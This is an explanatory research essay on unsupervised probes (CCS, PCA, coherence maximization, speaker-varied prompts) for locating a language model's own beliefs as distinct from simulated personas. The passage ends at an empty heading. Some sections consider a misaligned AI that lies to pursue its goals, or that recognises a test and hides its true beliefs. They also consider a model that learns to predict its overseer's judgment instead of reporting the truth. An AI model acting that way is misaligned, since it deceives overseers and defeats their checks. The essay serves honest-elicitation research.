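Mutual information also gives the maximum penalty, 1 bit, to two heads that use the same feature but always give opposite answers. Rewarding disagreement would be simpler, but it would favour such a pair. For belief directions, the mutual information penalty would stop a search from counting a probe and its reversed copy as two candidates. A further optional penalty discourages heads from giving the same answer to every unlabelled photograph.

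On a simple problem with points in a plane, 20 linear heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the labelled points. The method also worked on photographs of birds, where Lee and colleagues arranged the labelled examples so that waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. After a few extra labels had selected the better of two heads, the method reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two classifiers trained separately, with the same selection step, reached only 36.0%. Separate training had not produced a good classifier to select, so running the same search many times may not be a reliable way to build a list of directions.

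To look for beliefs this way, one could replace the labelled photographs with facts on which all candidates agree, and the unlabelled ones with disputed questions. But rival beliefs usually overlap. Suppose the model's own belief and common opinion agree on 90% of the disputed questions. Their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, while a coin toss for each question shares no information with either, so the penalty would favour the coin toss over common opinion. Burns's search has the same problem if "decorrelated" refers to verdicts, since the correlation between these two views is 0.8.

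The experimenter can reduce the overlap by choosing questions on which the views often differ, but must already have some idea of what the views are. The experimenter also needs new questions to rule out directions whose answers are effectively random, since a linear probe can match almost any set of answers to a few questions.

### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Later work has made it easier to produce lists, though mostly lists of directions. Schouten and Bloem replaced the repeated searches of recursive CCS with a single calculation that has no random start. For a direction v of length 1, they in effect compute

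−2 Σ (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activations in a pair and the sum runs over all the pairs. Each product is negative when the two texts get scores of opposite sign, so the total is large when v separates many pairs strongly. The calculation finds the direction with the highest total, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on.

The totals also give a rough idea of how many features there are. For Amazon reviews, the first total was clearly higher than the rest. For COPA, the totals for pleasantness and for the correct answer both stood out. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the totals were more spread out. They were consistently more spread out on the datasets where CCS gave different results from different random starts.

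This method can still miss candidates that overlap. In the example with two-entry activations (T, O), suppose the model's belief and common opinion are equally strong and agree on 90% of the questions. The first direction on the list is (1, 1), which adds the two views, and the second is (1, −1), which subtracts one from the other. The first gives a score of zero whenever the views disagree, and the second gives zero whenever they agree. Both views can be recovered by combining the two scores, but neither direction on the list is the model's belief or common opinion.

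*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses labels to build its list. It trains a probe on several kinds of truth together, including empirical, logical, ethical and fictional truth, then deletes the probe's direction and trains another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the first five directions all worked well on every kind. Repeating the process on each kind separately, after deleting four of those directions, produced directions that remained accurate on their own kind but fell towards chance on the others. At least some directions at right angles therefore differ in which kinds of truth they work on.

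The same work offers a better measure of similarity than the angle. For directions w_A and w_B, it is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. Two of the noisy copies would have a correlation close to 1, even though their directions are at right angles. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Like the count of shared answers, it can't reveal differences between the probes that don't appear in the test data.

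Other lists include only directions that change what a model does. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other. Adding any of the directions should make the model say "Yes" to a false statement, and deleting it should make the model say "No" to a true one. They also tested random mixtures of the directions in each set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mixtures switched every answer, even with five directions. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they switched 100% of answers with two directions, 53.7% with three and 27.1% with five.

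These results support Roger's point that mixtures of good directions can be good too. But the statements were about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, on which the model and ordinary people would mostly agree. Each of the five directions can change an answer about Paris, but there is no evidence that they represent different opinions.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test to the directions that make models refuse requests. They required that deleting either of two directions barely change how strongly the model represents the other. They found several directions that met this condition and affected refusals more than random directions did. The effect weakened as they looked for more, either because the search became harder or because few independent directions were left. A similar search for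 beliefs would face the same uncertainty about when to stop. It could also count two separate copies of the same belief as two candidates.

All these lists apply to particular layers and prompts. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified new statements of the same form almost perfectly, but they labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers, they worked on both forms. Directions for judging arithmetic appeared in later layers than those for simple facts. A list made at an early layer would therefore include directions that depend on the wording and omit some that appear only later.

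### Could there be too many to list?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the list may be long. If it helps a model to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, the model may have a consistent feature for each of them. They also point to *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more at nearly right angles. If beliefs are stored this way, recursive CCS can't list them all, and deleting one direction also removes part of others.

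In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that some features may appear only under particular prompts. Burns's hypothesis allows for this because it concerns features that a model represents consistently. A model might well represent only a few views under one neutral prompt. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model's own knowledge is missing under some prompts, in which case a short list of candidates could omit that knowledge, the one candidate that matters.

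Some of the candidates could also be almost identical. When a capable model reasons about whether one of its beliefs is wrong, it may represent an agent that differs from it only on that belief. The agent's beliefs would be as coherent and well informed as the model's own, so it would be hard to choose between the two sets even with a complete list of candidates.

The evidence for this view is mostly conceptual. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They got inconsistent probes with low accuracy, and couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong, the model was too weak or the code had a bug. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was about 90–95% likely to be correct, and one put it at 75%. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, so the failure is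 weak evidence about what stronger models represent.

They also saw no evidence that any of the features CCS had found was the model's own knowledge. A probe that matches human labels most of the time could instead be detecting the beliefs of a person the model is simulating. They said they would substantially change their minds about unsupervised methods if there were an objective way to tell whether a search had recovered the model's own knowledge. A longer or more accurate list of directions would not provide such a test.

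## Can confidence, simplicity or extra logic identify the right one without labels?

Burns sketched two tests that could help choose among the candidates a search finds, without using labels. One compares how confident the candidates are, and the other examines where they disagree.

### Confidence where people have no answer

Besides the direction for the model's own beliefs, the most obvious candidate is a direction for what a human would say. A sufficiently capable model will have some information that no human has. On questions that depend on this information, Burns expected the direction for human opinion to give a probability near 0.5 and the direction for the model's beliefs to give one near 0 or 1.

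The probabilities of "Yes" below are invented, for three questions that the model can answer and no human can.

| | Model's own belief | Human opinion | Simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Question B | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Question C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| **Average distance from 0.5** | **0.47** | **0.02** | **0.45** |

The test eliminates human opinion but not the expert, a character the model simulates as knowing as much as it does. On question C, the expert is as confident as the model but gives the opposite answer. The model's own belief has a slightly higher average, but a rule that picked the highest average would reward overconfidence. For example, the Ptolemaic astronomer, who flatly denies there is life on Europa, would get the maximum of 0.5 on that question.

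If a candidate's two probabilities for a pair add up to 1, its CCS loss is min(p, 1 − p)², which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0009 when p is 0.97. Burns's test therefore amounts to computing the CCS loss on hard questions only, and its usefulness depends on how well the experimenter chooses those questions.

When Burns posted the idea on a forum, a reader objected that a simulated human could be confident and wrong. This is likely when people think they have all the relevant information, as when someone watches doctored footage of a vault and is sure the diamond is still there. Burns replied that the experimenter can pick questions on which people clearly have no opinion, and the reader agreed that this might work. But it works only for human opinion, because nobody can pick questions on which every character the model might simulate is unsure.

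The model must also be able to answer the questions. If it can't determine whether there is life on Europa, its own belief should be near 0.5 too, and the test will favour the most dogmatic persona. People who can't answer a question often can't tell whether the model can.

Existing methods also produce confident scores on questions that have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school maths problems with political value judgments and scored both using Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, the maths solutions would get extreme scores and the value judgments middling ones. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every method without labels for the task itself, the maths solutions accounted for less than 60% of the variance in the scores. A share of 50% would mean no difference in confidence, and at 60% a typical maths score is only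 about √(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.2 times as far from the average as a typical political score.

Canavan and colleagues caution that the two kinds of text were so different that some methods sorted them by source. The model may also have real political leanings, in which case its scores on the value judgments weren't simply a mistake. This would still be a problem for the confidence test, since a direction could be confident because it represents a point of view.

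### Predicting where two candidates disagree

Burns also considered a rival direction that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system has goals that its developers didn't intend, and it might lie to achieve them. The confidence test can't eliminate this direction, because the system could know as much as the model and be just as confident. But Burns thought that a deliberate liar has to keep track of its lies, which should make the lies easier to predict from the liar's own representations than from an honest speaker's.

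Suppose that one of two candidates, A and B, is the model's own belief and the other is the simulated liar's answers. The experimenter doesn't know which is which, but can proceed as follows:

1. Mark every question on which A and B disagree. If one of them is always honest, these are exactly the questions on which the other lies.
2. Train a classifier to predict the marks from the representations behind A's answers.
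3. Train another to predict the marks from the representations behind B's answers.
4. Reject the candidate whose representations predict the marks better.

For example, if the AUROC is 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B, then A is the liar. None of the steps requires the correct answers.

The procedure assumes that A and B have separate representations, but both verdicts may be present in the same activation. A and B disagree when exactly one of them answers "Yes", a combination known as *exclusive or*. A linear probe can't compute this from the two verdicts alone. However, a commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues reported that language models seem to encode some combinations of this kind along separate directions. If so, a classifier could predict the disagreements from any activation that contains both verdicts, even if nobody is lying.

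Burns's reasoning also requires the rival to represent lies rather than mistakes. Someone who knows about the popular misconception about the northern summer can predict that most people will get that question wrong, but someone who holds the misconception may not know that anyone disagrees. So if the rival is common opinion and the model is better informed, the marks would be easier to predict from the model's side, and the experimenter would reject the model's own belief as the lie. To use the test safely, the experimenter would already need to know what kind of rival was on the list.

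Finally, Burns assumed that the simulated liar wouldn't know about the test and adapt to it. The forum reader worried that the model itself, if deceptive, might recognise a test and produce only the activations that fit human beliefs. The model's own belief would then be missing from the list.

### Is an honest report simpler?

Christiano, commenting on Burns's proposal, put more weight on simplicity. If a model represents truth linearly, a probe can report it with a single weighted sum of the activation's entries. A reporter that gives answers meant to look true to the people checking it has to work out what they would believe, which takes many more steps. Restricting the search to simple probes should therefore favour honest reports. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to eliminate most of the remaining alternatives.

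This argument works against a reporter that has to simulate a human itself, but it is weaker if the model has already done the simulation. Common opinion may then have its own direction, and a probe for it would be exactly as simple as a probe for the model's own belief. Burns even guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would call true and no other version of truth.

Christiano was less sure about the knowledge that matters most, which is what a model understands and humans don't. He saw no obvious reason for a model to represent the truth of an English sentence about such things in a very simple way. Burns had a similar worry and gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman grasp of its games has no connection to language. A language model might likewise know something without computing whether a particular sentence about it is true.

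Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would stay simpler than giving whatever answer scored best in training, at least until models were some way past human level. Burns gave about a 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth simply. Most of that probability came from cases where developers could easily make this happen, for example with a suitable prompt.

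### From simplicity to prominence

Linear probes all have the same number of weights, but one could still call a probe simpler if its weights are smaller. This turns out to be a preference for prominent features. Suppose the true and false texts lie at distances d and −d from the midpoint along some direction. To give a probability of 0.95 to the true ones, a probe along that direction needs weights of total length

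logit(0.95)/d = ln(19)/d ≈ 2.94/d

The length of the probe's weight vector is about 1.5 for a prominent feature with d = 2 and about 5.9 for a faint one with d = 0.5. The probe therefore has smaller weights when its feature separates the texts more widely, whether that feature is the model's belief or somebody else's opinion.

Prominence also explains most of CCS's success. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, does almost as well when applied to the differences within contrast pairs. Its average accuracy was two percentage points below that of CCS in the original experiments by Burns and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues found that, on Chinchilla, sorting the differences into two clusters did about as well as CCS and varied less between random starts.

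The two approaches are more alike than they look. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along a direction, normalised so that each averages zero. Principal component analysis looks for the direction with the largest average value of

(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻

The squared difference between a pair's two scores equals the sum of their squares minus twice their product. The squares are large when the scores are extreme, which resembles the confidence term in CCS. Subtracting the product increases the total when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency term. A pair with scores (1, −1) contributes 4, while (0.1, −0.1) contributes 0.04 and (1, 1) contributes nothing. Emmons credited this decomposition to Nora Belrose.

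Principal component analysis can miss a direction that is easy to read when truth isn't the most prominent difference. Schouten and Bloem tried it on statements about which country a city lies in, using activations from the full stop at the end. The top direction was 51% accurate, but the second was 97%. For comparisons between numbers, the top three directions were near chance and the fourth reached 94%.

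Canavan and colleagues varied the prominence of a distraction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and modified one at random. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with the modified solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement was the most prominent of these features to the model. If so, preferring prominent directions is most risky when the rival direction represents somebody's opinion, which a search for the model's beliefs most needs to avoid.

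### Adding more logic

CCS checks only that a statement and its denial get opposite answers. Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, proposed adding further laws of probability. For any statements P and Q, exactly one of four combinations is true, so their probabilities should satisfy

p(P and Q) + p(P and not Q) + p(not P and Q) + p(not P and not Q) = 1

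A stronger version requires p(P and Q) + p(P and not Q) = p(P), and similarly for not P.

One aim was to remove the confidence term, since a sensible belief about a coin toss should be at 0.5, not near 0 or 1. Without that term, a CCS probe could assign 0.5 to every statement. The new rule prevents this because the four combinations would then add up to 2 instead of 1.

But the rule for "and" allows another empty solution. A probe could give 0.5 to every simple statement and 0.25 to every statement joined by "and". The four combinations of two statements and their negations then add up to 1, and the two that contain a given statement add up to 0.5, the probability of that statement. Both versions of the rule hold even though the probe detects only the word "and". The experimenter can catch this with statements that repeat or contradict themselves. "Cats are mammals and cats are mammals" should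 get the same probability as "cats are mammals", and "cats are mammals and cats are not mammals" should get zero.

In a follow-up post in February 2023, Hänni went further and described a search for *full probabilistic coherence*. This requires that some assignment of probabilities to complete descriptions of the world could produce all of the probe's answers. The post also covers conditional probability, which should satisfy

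p(P given Q) × p(Q) = p(P and Q)

Putting this into ordinary language is difficult. Take the sentence "If it rains, the match will be cancelled." Suppose the chance of rain and a cancellation is 0.3, the chance of rain without a cancellation is also 0.3, and the chance of no rain is 0.4. The sentence then has three possible values:

- As a conditional probability, it is the chance of a cancellation given rain: 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.
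- As a logical implication, it is false only if it rains and the match goes ahead: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- If the model simply joins the two claims with "and", it is 0.3.

If the experimenter assumes one reading of a sentence and the model uses another, the loss will penalise a coherent belief. Hänni pointed out this ambiguity and suggested starting with carefully chosen sentences, such as claims that a famous building's height lies in a certain range. Burns thought that the open models available at the time might handle "and" and "or" too poorly for the extra rules to help. When the follow-up post appeared, the only experiments in it that had been run were some that predated its framework.

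Suppose all of this works perfectly. Joining the four questions in the invented astronomer example in pairs with "and" gives six compound questions, for ten questions in total. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings of the ten have zero CCS loss. If a compound must be true exactly when both of its parts are, the labels of the four original questions determine the other six, and only 2⁴ = 16 labellings remain.

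That is a large reduction, but the 16 labellings include every possible way of answering the four original questions, so the model's own belief, common opinion and the astronomer's view all remain. This happens whenever the original questions are logically independent, because any set of answers to them can be extended consistently to all their compounds. Extra logic eliminates only opinions that contradict themselves, so it can't rule out the views of a sensible speaker.

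Hänni noticed a similar problem with searching for a model's preferences. One could look for a feature that obeys the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, but ranking gambles by the average value of any quantity would also satisfy them.

### The simulated-agent objection

Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a general objection. They accept that extra consistency rules could eliminate trivial features, such as whether a text ends in "Banana" or "Shed". But they expect powerful models to simulate the beliefs of other agents. Those beliefs will also have the general properties of knowledge, so a test for these properties can't distinguish a simulated agent's knowledge from the model's own.

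The simulated agent doesn't have to be human. For example, a superhuman AI system with bad goals would probably have a very good model of one with good goals. The agent could also be the near-copy mentioned earlier, which differs from the model in only one belief. The copy would be as confident as the model on hard questions. It would be mistaken rather than lying, so the lie-awareness test wouldn't apply. If the model stored the copy's beliefs the same way as its own, they would be just as simple to read, and they could satisfy every law of probability.

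Extra logic makes one kind of near-copy harder to maintain. If the copy is wrong about P and coherent, it must also be wrong about other things that bear on P. An agent that denies that the Earth orbits the Sun has to explain the seasons and the apparent motions of the planets differently. The more logical constraints a search imposes, the further the error spreads, and the more likely it is to reach something people can check. But coherence alone can't show which of the two versions is the model's.

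The direct evidence that these methods find simulated beliefs is weaker than it may seem. In the experiment where probes tracked Alice's opinion, the prompt stated that she thought a film review was positive or negative, then ended with "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probes might have detected only whether the two words matched. That would have produced the same outputs without representing anything about Alice's beliefs.

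Work on opinions gives better evidence that coherence fits many speakers. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) asked a model to fill in survey answers for a named group, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of answers that best predict one another according to the model. They used those answers as examples in a prompt and measured how well Llama-3.1-70B predicted the group's answers to new questions.

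On questions about different countries, the model was right 71.7% of the time with these examples and 71.2% with examples from real survey data. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the answers to make them less coherent but equally accurate, performance fell by about eight points on both surveys. Coherence therefore helps to recover the view of whichever group the prompt names, so it doesn't single out the model's own view. These results come from the model's output and don't show how it stores opinions internally. For Nigeria, Russia and American independents, the method gave no significant gain over a prompt without examples.

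Coherence can favour a particular speaker even if the prompt doesn't name one, though not necessarily the right one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions, then rewrote its answers in light of the others over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, despite outnumbering them three to one. The experiment measured style rather than belief, and its designers describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked.

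The same problem affects concepts that the model has no reason to consider. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers labelled poems as better if they mentioned the sun, without telling the model about this rule. Internal coherence maximization did no better than chance at finding the preference. Coherence favours ideas that the model already associates with the task, so the prompt and the model's tendencies strongly influence which view the method finds.

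### What would change the critics' minds?

In their 2023 post, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that unsupervised consistency methods would not be directly helpful for alignment at about 70%. They named three findings that would make them substantially more optimistic:

- *Different encoding*: a demonstration, from the model's internal mechanism, that it stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge.
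- *A principled loss*: an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge.
- *An objective check*: a way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a search has recovered.

They found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently, but had tried and failed to find a way to search for the difference. Hänni and colleagues had suggested asking the model to write as North Korean state news, then using labels to find a direction for what that outlet would call true. After doing the same for many other speakers, the experimenter could look for something that their directions share and the direction from CCS lacks.

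Research since 2025 has come closest to the finding about different encoding, but hasn't clearly established it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with further training after pretraining implicitly recognise their own text. Their predictions for the next word are much less spread out when they continue text they generated, so they can distinguish themselves from other writers in at least one respect. But this doesn't show what a model believes, since it could recognise a passage that it wrote as the Ptolemaic astronomer without believing any of it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) addresses belief more directly by trying to distinguish a model that merely plays a role from one that has adopted the role's beliefs.

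Without labels, there is no objective way to check whether a search found the right direction, so a failed search can go unnoticed. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested, including combinations of several probes, was reliable across all their datasets.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why a principled loss is hard to find. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns from an engineer's feedback to judge whether code is correct. If the feedback is always right during training but subtle bugs could fool the engineer later, a model that reports its own belief and one that predicts the engineer's judgment will both get perfect scores in training. They prove that a training procedure with no preference between models that perform equally well may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes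 in training that the model can learn to predict, every optimal model will predict the engineer's judgment instead of reporting its own belief.

The theorem covers training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't exclude a method that reads activations or one that favours simple reporters. Such a method would need a criterion that favours the honest model over the model of the engineer, and Friedl and colleagues don't propose one.

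## What does changing the implied speaker in the prompt reveal?

Tests without labels compare how candidate directions classify statements under one prompt, and a direction that represents a well-informed persona's beliefs can pass all of them. An experimenter can also change the speaker implied by the prompt while keeping the statement the same. For example, "The Earth orbits the Sun" could appear in an encyclopedia entry or in a letter by a Ptolemaic astronomer who mentions the claim to reject it. A direction that represents the current speaker's belief should give the statement a high score in the entry and a low score in the letter, while a direction that represents the model's own belief should give it a high score in both.

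### Separating truth from endorsement

Ordinary text rarely separates these two directions, because speakers are usually right about ordinary facts. Suppose a direction gives 1 to every statement the speaker endorses and −1 to every one the speaker denies, whether or not it is true. If speakers endorse 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and deny the rest, true statements average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and false ones average −0.8, so the direction would look like a good truth detector.

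A two-by-two design avoids this by using every combination of truth and endorsement. The average scores below are invented.

| | Speaker endorses it | Speaker denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **True statement** | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| **False statement** | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The effect of truth is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

(2.0 + 1.6)/2 − (−1.4 − 2.0)/2 = 1.8 − (−1.7) = 3.5

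The effect of endorsement is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column:

(2.0 − 1.4)/2 − (1.6 − 2.0)/2 = 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5

Truth changes the score seven times as much as endorsement does, so this direction isn't simply the speaker's opinion.

The two averages can miss a direction that represents whether the speaker is right. Such a direction could score 2 and −2 in the top row and −2 and 2 in the bottom row, which would make both effects zero. To detect it, the experimenter has to compare the effect of endorsement on true statements with its effect on false ones. In the table, these effects are 0.4 and 0.6, which are close.

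Whether 0.5 is a large effect depends on how much irrelevant context changes the score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters by changing the sentences before a statement. If the earlier sentence says that four children are playing in water, "The children are wet" should become more probable, and the probes did generally respond to context. But their outputs often also changed when the earlier sentence was unrelated or consisted of random characters. A speaker experiment therefore needs a control, such as a sentence about what the speaker had for breakfast. If that also changes the score by 0.5, the endorsement effect is not evidence that the direction follows the speaker.

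Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used this kind of design on Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a claim that the pitcher contains either oat milk or almond milk, which gives all four combinations of whether the claim is true and whether Noor believes it.

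Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for Noor's view and for the view of an all-knowing observer. The probes read the activations of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads were accurate for the observer's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads carried both views. So a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts of a story. Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own, but the model has no independent view of what an invented pitcher of milk contains, because its only information about the pitcher comes from the narrator.

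### Alice's opinion of a film

An experimenter can keep one direction fixed and measure how its scores change with the implied speaker, or rerun the search under each prompt and see which direction it finds. Farquhar and colleagues reran the search, so their experiments don't show how a fixed direction's scores change with the speaker.

The experiments used Chinchilla 70B, with 50 random starts for each method. In the film review experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, and stated her opinion as "positive" or "negative" at random. Each text ended with "I think it is" and one of the same two words.

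CCS and the two other label-free methods Farquhar and colleagues tried predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. When the added words were "Banana" and "Shed", only some CCS runs picked them up, but the runs did not split this way with Alice's opinion. The sentiment was still present in the activations, which formed two main groups according to Alice's opinion, each divided into smaller groups by sentiment. With a version of the model T5 trained to follow instructions, they had to state Alice's view about five times to get a similar result.

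Their caveat about matching words is serious because a probe that only compares two words would pass every test in CCS. Suppose the probe gives 1 if the last word repeats Alice's word and 0 if it doesn't. When Alice thinks the review is positive, the pair gets (1, 0), and when she thinks it is negative, the pair gets (0, 1). The loss is zero in both cases, and the probe's output always matches Alice's opinion. Subtracting the average activation of each group doesn't remove this signal, since about half the texts in each group repeat Alice's word.

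Another possible explanation is that the probe represents what the speaker of the prompt's last sentence is about to say. That speaker is "I", and the prompt has just established that everyone copies Alice, so such a probe would also return Alice's opinion.

Expressing Alice's view in different words would help separate these explanations. If the text said that she walked out after twenty minutes, a probe would have no word to match. If the sentence about copying her were removed, the speaker, "I", could disagree with her.

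### Alice avoids the word "company"

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described Alice's general habit instead of giving her opinion on each text. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, because she opposed capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting it there.

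Half the texts were about companies. A probe that always gave Alice's answer would be wrong on these and right on the rest, so its overall accuracy would be 50% whichever end of the direction counted as "true". Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the texts about other topics to choose which end counted as "true". Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing well on everything else. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. The other label-free methods remained accurate, although the activations formed four clusters that could have been divided by topic or by Alice's answer.

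This is better evidence than the film reviews that a search can find a direction tied to a character, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the character's belief. In the prompt, Alice *wants to avoid saying* "company", so she may know that the text is about a company. Each text also ended with a sentence like "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If she is avoiding the right answer, the sentence reporting her wrong choice is true. A probe that correctly classified the whole sentence as true would therefore appear to track her view. A cleaner test would give Alice a sincere false belief and end every prompt with the same claim about the world.

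### A careful professor

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a prompt change that a researcher might make without intending to interfere with the search. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One version of the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who was told to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid popular myths.

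On Chinchilla, the label-free methods were more accurate when the prompt included the professor than with a plain prompt. A version that kept the instructions but left out the professor also improved accuracy, so the improvement didn't depend on naming an expert. The instructions may still imply a careful writer, though. On other models, the differences between prompts were less systematic, and accuracy on the original T5 mostly stayed near chance.

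Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't affect a method that detected knowledge. That is a little too strong, because the instruction can change what a question means. "What happens if you break a mirror?" could be about glass or about a superstition. But researchers still have to choose a prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues found no principled reason to prefer one over another.

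### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

A model whose speakers reliably disagree makes it easier to test the effect of changing only the speaker while holding the direction fixed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight models separately on each of 12 tasks. Each resulting model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the context and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob".

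Bob's errors follow rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 27 + 45 = 72 and accepts 27 + 45 = 82. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the *eastern* hemisphere, so he puts Sydney in the north.

Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about where a model represents each persona's knowledge:

- *Context-dependent*: a persona's knowledge is available only when that persona is present. There might be one shared feature for whatever the current speaker would call true, or a separate feature for each persona that stays dormant elsewhere.
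- *Context-independent*: each persona's knowledge is available in every context, even when another persona determines the output.
- *Chameleon*: only the truth, or the view of some typical persona, is available everywhere. The model adjusts this central view to suit the current speaker.

These make different predictions about a probe trained in one speaker's contexts and applied in the other's.

| Hypothesis | Alice's probe in Bob's contexts | Bob's probe in Alice's contexts |
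|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent, one shared feature | Bob's answers | Alice's answers |
| Context-dependent, separate features | Neither | Neither |
| Context-independent | Alice's answers | Bob's answers |
| Chameleon, with truth at the centre | Alice's answers | Not Bob's answers |

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe fully matches Alice's answers, and 0 means it fully matches Bob's. Probes trained on Alice's answers mostly kept giving her answers in Bob's contexts, while the model's output gave Bob's. Probes trained on Bob's answers likewise didn't switch to matching the output in Alice's contexts. They take both results as evidence that the knowledge is context-independent. They leave to future work a direct test of the chameleon hypothesis, which would change Alice's representation while Bob is answering.

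If Bob's answers can be read in Alice's contexts, then a direction for Bob stays the same when the speaker changes, just as a direction for the truth does. Changing the speaker can therefore rule out a direction that represents *whoever is speaking*, but not one that always represents a particular person. Ruling out the second kind requires statements on which that person is known to be wrong. Bob's direction may not even represent a point of view, because his rule for cities is a fact about longitude, which a model could represent without any reference to Bob.

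### How much of the truth did the probes recover?

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The best method, a labelled probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling when transferred from Alice's contexts to Bob's. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. Both of these probes use the model's last layer.

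In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check easy answers but need help with hard ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The paper reports that it recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling (the rounded figures here give about 76%). This average combines very different results, such as 92% on hemispheres and only 40% on a set of science questions.

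Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some in the later layers tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe performed close to its best on its training contexts.

CCS recovered 54% in the harder test, less than the labelled probes, but it rarely switched to Bob's answers. This version was trained only on Alice's easy questions, which required knowing which contexts were honest. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, with both speakers mixed together, it recovered only 15%. Someone with no labels and no list of trusted speakers would have to train CCS in roughly this second way.

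### What later work adds

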